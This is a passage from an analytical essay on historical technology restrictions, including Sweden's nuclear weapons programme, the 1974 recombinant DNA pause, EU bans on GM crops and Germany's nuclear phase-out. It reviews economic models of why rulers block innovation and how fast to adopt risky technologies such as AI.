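CoCom's members could only make Western technology harder for the Soviet Union to get. A government has far more power over its own scientists, farmers and electricity companies, but its own citizens bear the burden of the restriction. Since the 1950s, Sweden has given up a nuclear weapons programme, and American biologists and then their government have slowed genetic engineering for a time. The European Union (EU) has kept genetically modified (GM) crops out of nearly all its fields, and Germany has closed its nuclear power stations.

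Sweden and Germany practised restraint, and the American rules on genetic engineering were a form of pacing. The EU's policy was a filter because it stopped European farmers from growing most GM crops but let them feed those crops to their animals.

### Sweden's nuclear weapons programme

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and by 1968 it could have built them within a few years, according to Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010). The country was neutral and faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic. A military research institute studied weapons while a state-controlled company developed reactors that ran on natural uranium, which Sweden could mine at home. Such reactors also produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs. In an opinion article for The Spectator, Wennstrom describes an unfinished reactor that would mainly have made plutonium for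 the military. Sweden also had a supersonic aircraft, the Lansen, that could in theory have dropped small nuclear weapons on Soviet-controlled ports.

In 1954 the head of Sweden's armed forces publicly called for the country to acquire nuclear weapons. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and in 1958 parliament reached a compromise that let military researchers study how to protect the country against nuclear attack but not design a weapon. The rule was hard to enforce, because predicting a bomb's effects requires knowing a good deal about how it works. In 1985 the magazine *Ny Teknik* alleged that design work had continued until 1972 under the name of protection research.

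Jonter gives several reasons why Sweden abandoned its nuclear weapons plans, including public opposition, American pressure and stronger international norms against the spread of nuclear weapons. Civilian and military aims also conflicted, largely over fuel. From the mid-1950s the United States offered other countries enriched uranium for peaceful use, subject to inspection. Swedish power companies wanted it because it suited cheaper types of reactor, but Sweden could not lawfully use the plutonium from those reactors in weapons. Growing reliance on American fuel therefore made it harder for Sweden to keep the option of building a bomb.

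Wennstrom adds that the Social Democrats feared a party split, that the armed forces worried about the cost, and that the United States promised to protect Sweden with American nuclear weapons. If that promise was as firm as this suggests, Sweden relied on the American nuclear deterrent rather than doing without one. But it had no treaty guarantee until it joined NATO in 2024.

Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 19 August 1968. The treaty can't have been the main cause of Sweden's decision not to build a bomb, since political support for one had mostly gone by then. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes a country that wanted nuclear weapons in the 1950s and was a leader of the disarmament movement by the 1960s. But the treaty closed an option that was still technically open. A member can withdraw at three months' notice if it decides its supreme interests are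 in danger, but Sweden never has.

The restraint is also unusually well documented. In 1998 Sweden signed an agreement that gave international inspectors wider access to its nuclear sites. Its nuclear inspectorate, SKI, then published histories of the weapons programme, including Jonter's *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001) and SKI's *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden* (2002). It added the second to Sweden's official declaration under the agreement, as evidence that the country's nuclear ambitions were over.

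The programme therefore stopped. Giving up the bomb saved money that the armed forces preferred to spend on other things. The main loss was a possible protection against attack, and since no attack came, nobody can say what it would have been worth.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists showed they could join pieces of DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. They usually worked with *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Some worried that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people.

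In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other inserted DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the response to the new technique "remarkably swift".

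The letter also set out how the pause should end. It asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, to set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975. The government created the committee in October 1974, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

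Participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed that scientists should match their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. These included physical precautions, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The participants thought a few experiments should still wait. In May, the National Academy of Sciences approved a version of their conclusions, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975).

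Until then the pause had been called by scientists, not the state, and it had no legal force. Laboratories seem to have observed it, but it lasted only about seven months. In June 1976 the NIH issued its guidelines, which set four levels of physical containment and prohibited a short list of experiments. They bound NIH-funded researchers, and companies could follow them voluntarily.

There is some evidence that the rules were enforced. In 1977 it emerged that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned a rat gene using carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and had destroyed the clones. The rules also moved a little work abroad. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, to use a laboratory with the highest level of containment, but their samples turned out to contain rat DNA. Meanwhile,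 scientists working with the new company Genentech built the human insulin genes chemically, which avoided the strictest rules, and produced insulin that year. American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982.

The NIH's early guidelines were strict, but the lack of a clear procedure for revising them may have been a greater problem. Proposals to relax a rule could look like attempts to break it, and some members of Congress seemed ready to create a new regulatory agency. Meanwhile, evidence was accumulating that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to cause an epidemic. The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from 1979 and quickly in the early 1980s, and other industrial countries did much the same around that time.

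These restrictions probably delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most. That was a small sacrifice if the danger was real, but it may not have been. No laboratory caused an epidemic with the technique, which could mean that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary. Experience gained under containment led officials to relax the rules, much as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of an adaptive speed limit. Unlike that model, the American rules had no schedule for revision, which probably accounts for part of the delay.

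### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

Almost all GM crops have one or both of two traits. One lets the plant survive glyphosate, a weedkiller that farmers spray on the whole field. The other, known as Bt after the bacterium that supplied the gene, makes the plant poisonous to certain insects. Farmers in the United States, Canada, Argentina and China began growing such crops on a large scale in the late 1990s.

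The EU stopped approving genetically modified crops without passing a law to that effect. The last approvals before the freeze came in October 1998, for two varieties of carnation, according to a chronology on the website of GMWatch, a group that campaigns against the crops (*Commission approves Syngenta's maize*, 2004). In June 1999 France and Greece led calls for a moratorium at a meeting of environment ministers, supported by Italy, Denmark and Luxembourg. These five countries had enough votes to block approvals. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, a later legal finding was that the five countries, the European Commission or both had prevented approvals through what they did or failed to do.

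In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the EU had stopped approving biotech products. The EU told the WTO panel that there was no moratorium. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US trade representative's record of the case, the panel found in September 2006 that there had been a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. It found that the moratorium had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products at issue, and that several member states had, without properly assessing the risks, banned products that the EU had already approved.

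The EU lost on narrow grounds. The panel rejected most of the other complaints, and it did not rule on whether the crops were safe. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate against European trade, but a month later both sides agreed to suspend the arbitration. USTR still lists the dispute as pending.

The freeze had ended before the ruling. On 19 May 2004 the Commission approved a Bt sweetcorn from the Swiss company Syngenta, after national ministers had failed to agree either way. It did so partly because it thought the moratorium was legally indefensible, as Agence Europe reported in *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004). The approval covered imports for food, not cultivation. Syngenta still chose not to sell the sweetcorn in Europe, according to Times Higher Education's *Syngenta decides not to market GM product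 in the EU after all*.

Cultivation hardly recovered. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the growing of GM crops it had approved. Governments could cite reasons such as land use, farm policy or socio-economic effects, and did not have to show that a crop was dangerous. Seventeen countries opted out completely and two opted out for some of their regions, according to World Grain's *E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*. Germany opted out by asking companies to exclude its territory from their applications. None objected, according to *National prohibitions* by the BVL, Germany's federal food safety office.

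In 2025 the EU still allowed farmers to grow only one GM crop, a Bt maize called MON810. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, expected Spanish farmers to plant almost 70,000 hectares of it, about 95 per cent of the EU's total. Portugal grew the rest. Farmers worldwide planted a record 216 million hectares of GM crops that year, according to industry figures in AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. The EU's share was about 0.03 per cent.

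### Was it the rules that kept GM crops out?

Hansen and Wingender (2022), in *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops*, reject the idea that European farmers did not want GM crops. They cite evidence that European farmers were as keen on them as American farmers. They also found that countries that approved GM crops and countries that banned them had similar farm productivity, growing conditions and incomes before the crops appeared.

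They also cite the scandal over mad cow disease, which had left people with little trust in food regulators when the crops reached Europe, and the EU's slow approval process, which gave opposition time to build. Events in South America followed a similar pattern. Bolivia and Colombia let companies carry out risk assessments and field trials at the same time, and approved GM crops before opposition spread from Europe. Peru required one after the other, and its attempt to approve the crops failed.

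Low demand explains some of the pattern within Europe. Nine member states did not opt out in 2015, but only Spain and Portugal still grow MON810. It is useful only where the corn borer, a moth whose larvae eat maize, is a serious pest. Guerrero also describes MON810 as obsolete, which gives seed companies little reason to keep supplying it. But companies can't offer European farmers anything newer until the EU approves it, so regulation is partly responsible for weak demand too.

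Much of the technology went abroad. Spain's livestock industry depends on GM soya and maize from the United States, Brazil and Argentina. Hansen and Wingender found that countries that approved GM crops then exported more of them, and suggest that much of the surplus went to countries that ban growing them but allow imports. Research moved too. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States. Guerrero expects no new GM plants developed in Spain to reach the market within five years.

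### What the crop bans cost

Hansen and Wingender estimated the effect of GM crops on national harvests from data for 120 countries and 60 crops between 1986 and 2019. Farms that adopt GM seed may be better run than others, so comparing farms can mislead. They instead compared crops that have GM versions, such as maize, with crops that don't, such as wheat, within the same country and before and after approval. They then compared these changes with those in countries that never approved GM crops. In simplified form,

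$$\ln y_{ict} = \delta_{it} + \gamma_{ci} + \lambda_{ct} + \alpha_c\,n_{ict} + \varepsilon_{ict}$$

$y_{ict}$ is the yield of crop $c$ in country $i$ in year $t$, and $n_{ict}$ is the number of years since the country's first GM harvest of that crop. The term $\delta_{it}$ removes anything that affected all of a country's crops in a given year, such as a drought. The term $\gamma_{ci}$ allows for how well each crop suits each country, and $\lambda_{ct}$ allows for worldwide trends in each crop. The coefficient $\alpha_c$ is the extra yearly growth in yield that came with GM seed over roughly the first ten years.

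The gains depended heavily on where the crops grew. The table shows extra yearly growth in yields, in percentage points, for places with the incomes and frosts of India and of the United States:

| Crop | A country like India | A country like the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Maize | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Rapeseed | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Soya | 3.6 | −0.8 |

In the American column, only the figure for cotton is even weakly distinguishable from zero. Rich farmers already control pests and weeds by other means, and frost kills many pests and weeds. Most of the EU is closer to the United States than to India in both respects, so its bans probably reduced its harvests only slightly.

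European farmers lost income mainly because they had to spend more on controlling pests and weeds. Estimates from around 2010 put the forgone income at €443 million to €929 million a year, or about €4 to €9 for each of the EU's 102 million hectares of arable land.

Most of the harm fell on poorer countries. Hansen and Wingender calculate that GM crops raised the value of world farm output by $39 billion in 2019, and would have raised it by another $69 billion without any bans. Only about a third of the possible gain was realised. Sub-Saharan Africa, which is warm and poor and grows a lot of cotton and maize, had the most to gain. Many African governments chose to ban GM crops with exports to Europe in mind. Mexico legalised GM soya in 2012 and immediately withdrew permission because honey producers feared losing sales to the EU.

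The $69 billion estimate is of lost output, not lost income. Hansen and Wingender value the extra crops at American prices, although a larger harvest would have pushed prices down. They extrapolate the figures for Africa from countries such as Brazil and India, because only a few countries have approved GM crops. But the estimate leaves out savings on pesticides and labour.

The bans may also have added to greenhouse gas emissions, since lower yields mean farmers somewhere need more land. Researchers including Matin Qaim of the University of Bonn estimated that wider use of GM crops in the EU could save 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, about 7.5 per cent of the EU's farm emissions (University of Bonn, 2022). But the saving depends on higher yields, so it would be much smaller if GM crops raised European yields as little as they have American ones.

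### Gene-edited plants

The EU has since relaxed its rules for newer techniques such as gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with these techniques fell under the GM law of 2001. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and the European Parliament and national governments adopted them on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the 2001 law still covers these plants until the new rules apply on 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling.

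The regulation creates two categories, which the Commission explains in *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*. Category 1 plants have only changes that could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants, apart from a label on the seed bags and a ban on their use in organic farming. Category 2 plants, which have more complex changes, still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels on food, and member states can still ban their cultivation.

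According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), a plant that tolerates herbicides or makes a known insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the change to its DNA. Nearly all existing GM crops have one or both of these traits. Plants with genes from unrelated species, such as MON810, also remain under the old law. The EU has therefore narrowed its filter, but the filter still covers the crops that the EU spent 25 years resisting.

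### German nuclear power

Germany has twice decided to give up nuclear power. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that banned new nuclear power stations and gave each existing reactor a fixed amount of electricity to generate, equal to about 32 years of operation. On that schedule, the last reactors would have closed in the early 2020s. In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of 12 years. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused the accident at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Merkel's government shut eight of Germany's 17 reactors almost at once and soon passed a law to close the other nine by the end of 2022.

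The German government carried out the law almost exactly as written. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023, three and a half months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The state paid nuclear plant owners about €2.4 billion in compensation. Siemens, the country's largest engineering company, left the nuclear business in 2011. Germany no longer generates nuclear power, but it still imports some from neighbours such as France.

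The larger cost came from replacing the reactors' output. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) puts it at about $12 billion a year. Over 70 per cent of this was from air pollution deaths, because coal-fired power stations and imports made up most of the lost output. The paper estimates 1,100 additional deaths a year, a figure that Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes.

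Their method was to work out how each power station would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They had hourly records of what the stations produced. They used machine learning to find how each station's output responded to conditions such as demand, and then predicted its output with the nuclear capacity added back. In outline, the cost of the phase-out is

$$C = \sum_{h}\sum_{j} (q_{jh} - \hat{q}_{jh})(c_j + d_j)$$

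where $q_{jh}$ is what station $j$ actually produced in hour $h$, and $\hat{q}_{jh}$ is what it would have produced without the phase-out. The running cost per unit of electricity is $c_j$, and $d_j$ is the harm that its pollution or accident risk does to other people. Coal stations ran more than they otherwise would have, so they add to the total. Reactors ran less, so their fuel, waste and accident risk count as savings.

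The cost is €3 billion to €8 billion a year in the final version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022). The original estimate of $12 billion was worth nearly €11 billion, so the top of the new range is about a quarter lower. Most of the cost still comes from deaths. World Nuclear News reported in *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* that the phase-out also raised electricity prices, so consumers paid more and most producers made larger profits.

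The estimate depends heavily on the value placed on each death. In the first version, deaths account for 70 per cent of the $12 billion cost, or about $7.6 million for each of the 1,100 deaths. Halving that value would reduce the total to about $8 billion, still a large cost.

Defenders of the phase-out can make a stronger objection to the study's comparison. It measures the phase-out against a scenario in which the reactors kept running, but under the 2002 law most of them would have closed by the early 2020s anyway. The 2011 decision is therefore responsible only for bringing closures forward and cancelling an extension that was less than a year old. On this view, much of the cost is due to the 2002 policy.

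Germany was also building wind and solar power very quickly. If the nuclear exit helped to win political support for that expansion, then keeping the reactors would have meant less renewable power, and not all of the extra coal could be blamed on the exit. Nobody can observe what would have happened, though Germany could in principle have kept its reactors and built the wind farms as well. Power stations across the EU also share a cap on carbon emissions, so extra emissions from German coal may have forced cuts elsewhere. That would reduce the harm to the climate, but not to the people who breathed the smoke.

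The main argument for closing the reactors was the risk of an accident. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents that released large amounts of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, nine reactors would have such an accident about once every 800 years. Closing them would be worth €3 billion a year only if an accident cost about €2.4 trillion. That is roughly 14 times the cost of Fukushima, which Japan's government put at ¥21.5 trillion, or about €175 billion, in 2016. At the higher estimate of €8 billion a year, an accident would have to cost more than 35 times as much as Fukushima.

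An accident in a densely populated part of Germany could well have cost more than Fukushima, but probably not that much more. Jarvis and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers would have had to significantly overestimate the danger or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. They suggest that behavioural biases played a part and stress that voters know little about how air pollution affects health.

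## Why some restrictions lasted and others did not

Germany's exit from nuclear power survived an attempt to reverse it and took effect 21 years after the first law, whereas the biologists' pause of 1974 ended within seven months. Scholars offer several reasons for such differences. Rulers may block a technology that threatens their hold on power. Foreign rivals may force a state to drop a restriction it would rather keep. A country may also fall behind without restricting anything, because it can't spread the technology it has obtained. Going slowly may also be the right policy while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is.

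### Rulers who fear losing power

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) explain why some rulers oppose new technology even when it would make their subjects richer and raise tax revenue. New technology can enrich groups that then compete for power, and it can cause unrest in places where the ruler has no soldiers. If he loses power, nobody can credibly promise to compensate him afterwards. They call this the political replacement effect.

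Suppose power is worth 100 to a ruler, and he is sure to keep it if nothing changes. Innovation would raise its value to 110 but cut his chance of keeping it to 85 per cent. Allowing innovation is then worth 0.85 × 110 = 93.5 to him, so he blocks it, even though the country would be 10 per cent richer.

Now suppose that a foreign power threatens to invade, and that a backward country has only a 90 per cent chance of surviving. Blocking is now worth 90, so the ruler adopts the technology. In the full model, innovation reduces the danger without removing it, because the chance of survival rises with output. Ten per cent more output raises that chance from 90 to 99 per cent, so innovating is worth 0.85 × 0.99 × 110 = 92.6, which is still more than 90.

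The model also implies that neither the weakest nor the most secure rulers block. Subjects remove a ruler when doing so is cheap enough, and one who refuses to innovate gives them an extra reason, since his successor would innovate. The table applies the model's formulas to three rulers who differ only in how hard they are to remove:

| Ruler | Chance of keeping power if he innovates | Chance if he blocks | Value of innovating | Value of blocking |
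|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 58% | 66 | 58 |
| Fairly secure | 85% | 100% | 93.5 | 100 |
| Very secure | 95% | 100% | 104.5 | 100 |

Only the fairly secure ruler blocks new technology, because the weak ruler may well lose power whatever he does and the very secure ruler has little to fear. Rulers are more likely to block if they have income that does not grow with technology, such as landlords' dues from serfs. The very secure ruler would block too if he had such income worth more than 90.

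Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to nineteenth-century Europe. Britain's landowners, whose power was protected by the House of Lords, let industry grow, and so did Germany's once they had allied with the industrialists. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary felt less secure and opposed railways and factories. The tsars changed course only after losing the Crimean War. Industrial output per person in Russia rose by only a third between 1800 and 1860, while Germany's nearly doubled. Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations "necessarily speculative". They infer how secure each elite was partly from how it acted, and a poor country can stagnate even if nobody blocks industry.

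The Ottoman legitimacy model uses similar reasoning, except that its sultan fears losing tax revenue. Tokugawa Japan fits better. The shogunate closed the country partly out of fear of Christian converts and rich lords in western Japan, and reopened it when American warships arrived. In its last decade it began to modernise its navy and approved plans for Japan's first railway (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng 2018, *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*). Its fears proved justified in 1868, when a coalition of western domains overthrew it.

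Qing China is harder to explain, because it faced severe foreign threats from 1839 but reformed only in part. The court feared losing power. As Koyama and colleagues describe, it quietly encouraged scholars to criticise its strongest provincial governors, and in 1870 it refused to back Zeng Guofan when conservatives called him a traitor. After 1901 it set up provincial assemblies, which helped bring down the dynasty in 1911–12. A foreign threat does not always outweigh such a fear. If reform cut the ruler's chance of keeping power to 70 per cent in the example above, innovating would be worth only 76, and he would block reform despite the danger of invasion.

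The theory explains little about modern Europe because it assumes that people want the extra income and will remove a government that denies it to them. Many European voters did not want the technologies their governments restricted. Merkel's government closed reactors after Fukushima, and many Europeans distrusted the regulators who vouched for GM crops.

Economists have more often blamed groups that stand to lose money, such as the scribes of Paris and Istanbul. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this, because a group that keeps its political power can use it to take a share of the gains. British landowners, for instance, supported industry although it lowered the value of their land. But Comin and Hobijn estimate that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. In Mexico, honey producers who were in no danger of losing political power got the government to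 withdraw its approval of GM soya. Groups that stand to lose money can evidently get their way when the gain to everyone else is small or spread thinly.

### Rivals abroad

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that military and economic competition limits how far societies can choose their technologies. One country may turn down a useful technology for a time, but its rivals won't, and eventually they will outproduce or defeat it. On this view, restraint lasts only where competition is weak.

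In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested a worldwide version of this idea. In their model, firms that would lose from a new technology reward the government for keeping it out, while consumers reward the government for letting it in. The government also values technology because it helps win disputes with other states. When a few states hold most of the world's power, many disputes are so unequal that the weaker side backs down. When power is spread more evenly, better technology could decide more disputes, so governments have more reason to let it in.

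They measured how concentrated power was each year, using states' shares of the world's population, city-dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel output. They compared this with the growth in use of 20 technologies in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. Use grew by 4.3 per cent a year on average, and by 5.6 per cent when power was one standard deviation less concentrated.

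The result is less secure than one would expect from 82,567 observations, because the measure of concentration has only one value a year for the whole world. The test therefore compares 188 years, and anything else that changed worldwide could have caused part of the pattern. Danger from a country's own neighbours mattered much less in the data, although it ought to matter most to its government. When military spending by neighbours and great powers grew faster by one standard deviation, adoption rose by only about 0.2 percentage points a year.

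Concentrated power may also make denial easier. Milner and Solstad point out that a few dominant states can agree to withhold a technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology, but that each supplier gains by selling when many compete. CoCom faced this competition among suppliers, since Britain and Japan wanted to sell China the computers that the United States wanted to withhold.

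Koyama and colleagues argue that China and Japan responded differently to the Western powers because they differed in size. Both countries faced the same powers, so the presence of rivals alone can't explain the difference. The strength of their central governments can't explain it either, because the shogun directly ruled only 15 per cent of Japan and could not tax the rest, while the Qing emperor ruled through a single bureaucracy.

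Their model treats a country as a line that enemies can attack from either end. A government is strongest at its base and weaker further away, and the cost of strength rises with its square. Suppose that an attack of strength 10 threatens each end, and that a government's strength falls by 1 with every unit of distance. Two regional governments, each based at its own frontier, need a strength of 10 apiece and together pay 100 + 100 = 200. A single government in the middle needs a strength of 10 plus half the country's length. In a country 4 units long, it needs 12, which costs 144, so one government is cheaper. In a country 20 units long, it needs 20, which costs 400, so two are cheaper.

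Reform also brings in extra resources. Small states needed these badly, but large states had less to gain because their main handicap was distance. The smallest states, such as Korea and Vietnam, were too weak to survive.

This fits much of what China did. In 1858, while fighting Britain and France, it gave Russia its land north of the Amur River to avoid a war on two fronts. In 1874 its leading officials argued over whether to defend the coast or the inland frontier first. The provinces ran the arsenals and kept four separate fleets, which did not come to each other's aid. Japan, by contrast, replaced some 260 domains with a central government within a few years.

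Koyama and colleagues add that ordinary people in both Japan and China resisted reform. In 1873–74 Japanese peasants rose against the new land tax, schools and conscription. Some had heard that the government was drawing people's blood and sending it down the telegraph lines to foreigners. The Japanese army crushed the uprisings, while China's rulers were divided over reform and took no comparable action.

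Size explains the division of China's forces better than it explains the rest of Chinese policy. It didn't force the court to keep the classical examinations or restrict private factories. Koyama and colleagues also built the theory around China and Japan, which differed in many other ways. They suggest that it could account for the break-up of Tsarist Russia and the Ottoman Empire, but they use these cases to illustrate the theory, not to test it.

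Most of the lasting restrictions come from places where rivals had little power to punish states for them. No Japanese lord needed a flintlock, because no other lord had one. European farmers could do without GM seed because it would have raised their yields only a little, and their livestock could eat imported GM feed. When Germany gave up nuclear power, it could buy electricity from its neighbours.

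Sweden is the difficult case because it gave up pursuing nuclear weapons even though the Soviet Union was just across the Baltic. A firm American promise to protect it would explain this. If so, restraint depends on whether it leaves a country exposed, and having a protective ally can prevent that as well as having no enemy can.

### Spreading a technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than from being the first to have it. Many industries can use these technologies, which include steam engines, electricity and computers. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) extends the idea to armies. Ding and Dafoe think general-purpose technologies have arguably had deeper military effects than narrow inventions such as aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, which theories of military innovation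 usually focus on.

If this is right, a state loses little by letting others invent a technology but a great deal by limiting its use at home. The difference between China and Japan after 1868 supports this. China's shipyards were ahead of Japan's in the 1870s, but China kept most private firms out of industry while Japan spread technical skills widely, and twenty years later China's early lead mattered little.

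The Soviet Union also spread technology poorly within its own economy. CoCom tried to control which technology entered the country, but much of the Soviet lag arose in factories after the technology had arrived.

Some technologies need much more reorganisation than others. Milner and Solstad summarise Michael Horowitz's argument that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. A rifle needs little of either, and Chinese troops in 1894 had good rifles. A modern fleet needs a unified command, trained gunners and a reliable supply of shells, which China lacked. GM seed needs very little reorganisation because farmers can plant it with their existing equipment, which may be why it spread so quickly wherever governments allowed it.

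Nuclear weapons do not fit the argument that broad use matters most, since a state needs only a few to change how its enemies treat it. Tokugawa guns don't fit well either, because people across Japan used the matchlock but its design hardly changed for two centuries. A country can absorb a technology well and still let it stagnate when there is no demand for anything better.

Ding's argument is mainly about the harm a restriction does, but it also helps explain why some restrictions last so long. A lord with outdated guns would discover the problem in his first battle against a better-armed enemy, but no Chinese official could see the factories that private owners would have opened in the 1870s. Losses of this kind build up slowly and fall on people who don't know what they are missing, so few complain. China's restriction lasted until a lost war and a peace treaty ended it.

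### Waiting to find out

A government may also delay a technology because it expects to learn whether the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how fast a society should adopt a technology such as generative AI. In their model, the technology can spread to every sector and speeds up economic growth, but it may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors would then be unable to stop using it.

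Let $Q_O$ be what a sector produces with the old technology and $Q_N$ what it produces with the new one. In the simplest case, the sector should switch when

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta-1)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, $\mu$ is the probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then strike, and $\eta$ is the probability that the sector could not switch back. The square brackets contain what a trapped sector would lose, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the harm in excess of the new technology's output. The harm is $\delta$ times that output. The old and new technologies grow at rates $g_O$ and $g_N$, and $\rho$ is society's discount rate.

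Each year without a disaster is good news, so $\mu$ falls. Acemoglu and Lensman start it at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They expect a disaster, if there is one, after 20 years on average, give trapped sectors a probability of 50 per cent, and let the harm range from one to five times output. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. With these values, the formula gives the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology:

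| Years without a disaster | Probability that the technology is disastrous | Share using it if it grows at 2.6% a year | Share using it if it grows at 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

Adoption starts very slowly and then speeds up. Every sector has switched after about 40 years at the lower growth rate, and after almost 60 at the higher one. The better technology spreads more slowly because the harm grows with its abilities, and because a high growth rate makes the distant future count for more. In the formula, raising the rate from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent multiplies the weight on future harm by seven. Delay also loses little of the benefit when most of it lies far ahead.

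These numbers are only illustrative. The 60-year figure depends on a growth rate just 0.2 points below the discount rate. If the possible harm is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster. The model also leaves out rival countries that could adopt first and gain an advantage.

The most important assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if early use teaches people about the risks, it may be better to experiment in a few sectors. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, the economist Joshua Gans likewise recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause on AI, so that people can find the harms while they can still limit the damage. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, which has an adaptive speed limit, allows for learning both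 with and without use.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms adopt transformative technologies too fast, because they ignore some of the harm, and possibly in the wrong order across sectors. A social media company, for example, might profit from the uses that do the most damage. Taxes that differ by sector would correct this, but regulators may not know enough to set them. A simpler policy is a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors may adopt the technology freely while high-risk ones wait until a set date.

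The American rules on recombinant DNA worked much like this, and officials loosened them as evidence of safety came in. The EU's early policy on GM crops also fits, because other countries were growing the crops and Europe could learn from their experience at no risk to its own fields. But the EU still allows farmers to grow only one GM crop after almost 30 years of large-scale planting elsewhere. Waiting for evidence can't explain this, because the evidence has long been available.

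German nuclear power is a poor fit for a different reason. Germany shut eight reactors almost at once in 2011, so it was not locked into the technology, although an accident would have done permanent damage. The early modern rulers do not seem to have been pacing in this sense, because neither the sultans nor the shoguns set out to learn whether printing or foreign trade was safe, although the shogun Yoshimune relaxed the ban on foreign books in 1720.

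### Maas's catalogue of restraint

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He describes about twenty of them in *Paths Untaken* (2022), published on Verfassungsblog. Maas argues that restraint is more common than most people think, because they remember failed arms control but overlook weapons that were never built. He concludes that people should be less pessimistic about restraining AI.

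Critics object that many of these technologies were impractical, so giving them up required no restraint. Maas accepts that states dropped some because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant. But he thinks people too readily assume that a state would have raced to develop a technology if it had thought it feasible. He says some were dropped because of political infighting or bargaining between governments, and a few because of real concern about risk, treaties or reputation.

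Maas's examples support the critics more than he acknowledges. Nobody thought of the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving, until 1733, so nobody could have decided against it before then. Early research on neural networks stalled partly because money and hardware went to a rival approach. The 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which he also lists, never existed. Cost as well as risk ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, had no obvious military use. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era, but the United States stopped its wartime cloud seeding in 1972, five years before governments signed a treaty against it.

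One of his examples is closer to the Ottoman case than to restraint. For centuries, people in England did not build mechanised sawmills because many wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. If this is right, a rumour of a ban can hold back a technology much as a real ban would.

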